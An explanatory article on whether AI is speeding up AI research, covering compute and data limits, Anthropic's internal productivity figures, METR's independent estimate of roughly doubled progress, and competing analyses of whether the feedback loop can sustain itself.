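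Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Better AI might help, since judging results is itself a kind of thinking. But a judge also needs to learn from outcomes, and where outcomes take years to arrive, there are few examples.

### Chips, power and data

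A company that needs more experiments can buy more chips to run them. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past decade, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these trends have let the compute used in the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. Even if AI progress could go no faster than this, it would still be very fast by the standards of human science.

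Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. If the industry spent $500 billion on hardware one year and increased this 2.5-fold annually, after five years it would be spending about $49 trillion a year, more than a third of what the world now produces annually. If spending stopped rising, the compute that companies bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.5-fold a year.

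New computing capacity also takes time to build. The chipmaker TSMC began work on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Data centres need electricity, and power stations and transmission lines can take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and those chips cannot run experiments at the same time. A company also needs chips to serve its customers. Making the AI researchers more efficient frees some chips for experiments, but once the researchers use few chips, further efficiency gains can free only a few more.

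Data could be another limit. A model cannot work out by thought alone how patients respond to a drug that nobody has taken. Cunningham and colleagues cite research for and against the idea that a shortage of good data will hold AI back. One argument against a shortage is that most progress in algorithms has let models learn more from the same data. Genewein and colleagues think that models may be able to replace much of the missing data by acting in simulations and in the real world, though real-world data arrives no faster than events happen.

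### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Limited compute came up as a constraint in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Some researchers saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that companies could solve by expanding. Others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

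Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One, a PhD student, said most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones. The student also worried that models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional.

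A researcher at a leading AI company was more optimistic and thought that human time would stop being a major constraint on progress once models could reliably evaluate their own answers. People at these companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the latest systems, but they may also have joined the companies because they already believed in rapid progress.

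The interviews identify limits that informed people take seriously, but cannot measure their strength. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. AI systems have also improved greatly since the interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, whose results are easiest to judge.

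## How strong the feedback is inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, so they can observe the combined effect of all these limits. Their published numbers measure three different things: how much of the work AI does, how much faster people work with its help, and how much faster the models improve.

AI can take over much more of a company's work while its models improve only slightly faster. Suppose an engineer spends a third of her week writing code, and AI takes over all of it. She then gets through her projects only 1.5 times as fast. Model improvement may speed up by less than that, because it also depends on chips and on experiments that take as long as before.

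### How much of the work Claude does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The share passed 90 per cent in September, according to an October 2026 Infobae report on the company's securities filing. This measure cannot rise much further, however useful Claude becomes. It also gives a routine line of code the same weight as one that makes training cheaper.

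The share of research that Claude leads is more informative. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But the ratings behind this estimate came from Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic also used a Claude model to judge whether coding sessions had succeeded. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did the task and the person did not have to correct it. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, an engineer asked Claude why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, and the work would normally have taken two to three days.

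Anthropic says people are still much better than Claude at choosing goals. To measure one part of this skill, the company tested how well models choose the next step in an investigation:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken the work in an unhelpful direction.
2. It showed a model everything up to that moment and asked what to do next.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

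Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the comparison is not a fair contest between people and models, because it left out the moments when the researcher chose well. Even a model with the same judgement as the researcher would probably win more than half the time, because it is tested only on the researcher's mistakes. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either number alone.

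Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but people chose the problem, so this project is also mainly evidence about AI's ability to carry out research.

### How much faster people work

The typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Infobae reported that the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers are unlikely to have become over five times as productive in three months, so the amount of code is probably becoming a worse guide to how much they achieve.

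Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that, so the fixes did not save it four years of work.

Anthropic therefore also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. It asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

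The Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests interpreting "4x more productive" strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have staff who do all their work, including meetings, reading and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes a gain this large as very unlikely.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed. METR (2026) cited this difficulty in May when it reviewed an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It concluded that the survey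 was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in another METR survey estimated their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff may gain more because they have better models and more computing power, or they may be more optimistic. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, says that by November Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

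### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much faster models are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

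METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
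| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

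METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls its guess about AI's share substantially uncertain and thinks other causes were probably important when the acceleration began in late 2025.

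AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". This suggests that progress can speed up a lot while people still direct the important work.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed material to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

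METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free access to Claude for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

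Anthropic had independently reached a similar estimate. In the public version of its August risk report, it judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as closer to METR's view. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

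The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than more compute, is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

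### How a doubling compares with a tenfold speed-up of staff

Staff who say they are 12 times as productive might seem to contradict a measurement that progress has only doubled. Cotra argues that the two fit together. She did not work on METR's investigation or see the hidden evidence. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each contributes half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast to double the total, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Cotra allows for a range of about 2 to 3 times.
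2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments stays on trend, researchers must do the square of that range, or about 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. After several months, researchers may need to be about 10 times as fast.

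The result is close to what staff report, but both numbers are so uncertain that this is only weak confirmation. Step 2 assumes that extra thinking can compensate fairly well for limited experiments, which the data on AI companies' spending did not establish. If thinking were a very poor substitute for experiments, even making researchers enormously faster could not have tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Anthropic's supply of experiments did not also start growing faster, thinking must be a better substitute than the most pessimistic estimates suggest.

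The increase also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, whose equation for software progress gives compute a large weight, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20 per cent chance that by 2029 effective compute (which counts both training compute and better algorithms) would grow 3 times as fast. Superforecasters, who are forecasters with strong records, gave 8 per cent.

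### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

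In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. AI may have become more useful in the weeks between the two statements, or the company and Kavukcuoglu may have meant different things.

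Both statements could also be true of the same period. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the same rate. Progress would then look steady, even though it would have slowed without AI. To measure AI's contribution, Google DeepMind would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without it, which is harder than plotting the trend.

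Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have different models and use different indexes, so one company could be speeding up while the other is not. But Google's report is a reason not to treat the share of code that AI writes as a measure of acceleration, because that share was large at both companies and only one found a clear change in its rate of progress.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

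Even a doubling of progress does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because staff, chips and spending are still growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each model improvement would have to help research for progress to keep speeding up without that growth. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one point is a small step, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

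Their calculation applies the condition that each gain in algorithms must lead to at least enough extra research to produce the next gain of the same proportion:

1. Algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year, while research effort has also grown about threefold. The returns to research, *r*, are therefore about 1, so a further 1 per cent improvement in algorithms takes 1 per cent more research effort.
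2. Past models show that 1 per cent more training compute adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient add the same amount.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent.
4. Dividing 1 by 0.065 gives about 15. Each full point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

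To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start and a fourfold speed-up at the end, as staff reported for Mythos Preview. This works out to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. Because that is below the 15 per cent threshold, they concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it was getting stronger.

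The estimate of 9 per cent could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very probably overestimated their speed-up, and research productivity rises less than staff speed because research also needs compute. If the true speed-up was twofold, the gain was only about 4 per cent per point.

But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and AI probably helped much more towards the end. If the entire fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

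The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table applies the same calculation to the lowest and highest estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns to research (*r*) | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | About 42 per cent |
| 3-fold | 1 | About 15 per cent |
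| 10-fold | 2.1 | About 7 per cent |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold a year recently. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than algorithms are improving, *r* is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent.

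The newer staff reports are also inconclusive. The reported figure rose from 4 times in March to about 12 times in the autumn, tripling in roughly seven months. If models kept gaining about one point a month, as they had over the period Cunningham and colleagues studied, the increase comes to about 17 per cent per point, close to the threshold. If they gained two points a month, it comes to only about 8 per cent. Both calculations assume that the staff's impressions are accurate.

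### Naam's sceptical reading

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is much weaker than this. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects progress to remain extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains on tests have sharply diminishing effects, and that each step forward takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to maintain the current pace.

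His chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate puts the loop below the threshold by a factor of less than 2. If the loop were 5 to 10 times below it and the rest of their calculation stayed the same, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research productivity. Over 16 points, AI would then have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is much less than Anthropic's staff reported, but it overlaps with the 1.4 to 2 times in METR's wider survey of technical workers. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much a faster employee speeds up research as a whole.

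The economics writer Noah Smith said in his introduction to the essay on his blog that he was agnostic because Naam's case rests on many assumptions. He also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, since AI may soon surpass people at most things even without an intelligence explosion.

Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings, published less than six weeks later, are evidence against that claim. Mowshowitz explains why people outside Anthropic could have missed the change. The scores of public models are consistent with Mythos Preview being a single large jump and progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Internal models that Anthropic had not released make this explanation much less plausible, and including more recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

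*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers two less dramatic explanations for the Mythos Preview jump. The model may have been unusually large, in which case later progress could return to a slower pace, but METR's finding about training compute makes this less likely to explain the whole acceleration. Or Anthropic may have optimised its models for the tests it uses internally, which would make its scores look better than those from independent testers. This is harder to dismiss because METR's main estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the index.

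METR's findings do not refute Naam's main claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19. AI could have caused a one-time increase, with the rate then staying at 19 as long as the company keeps adding chips and staff at the usual pace. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the rate would keep rising, perhaps to 25 and then 35, even if the company stopped adding them. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's comparison of two periods can show that the rate has risen, but showing that the rise is self-sustaining would require a longer record and an estimate of how much the extra chips and staff contributed.
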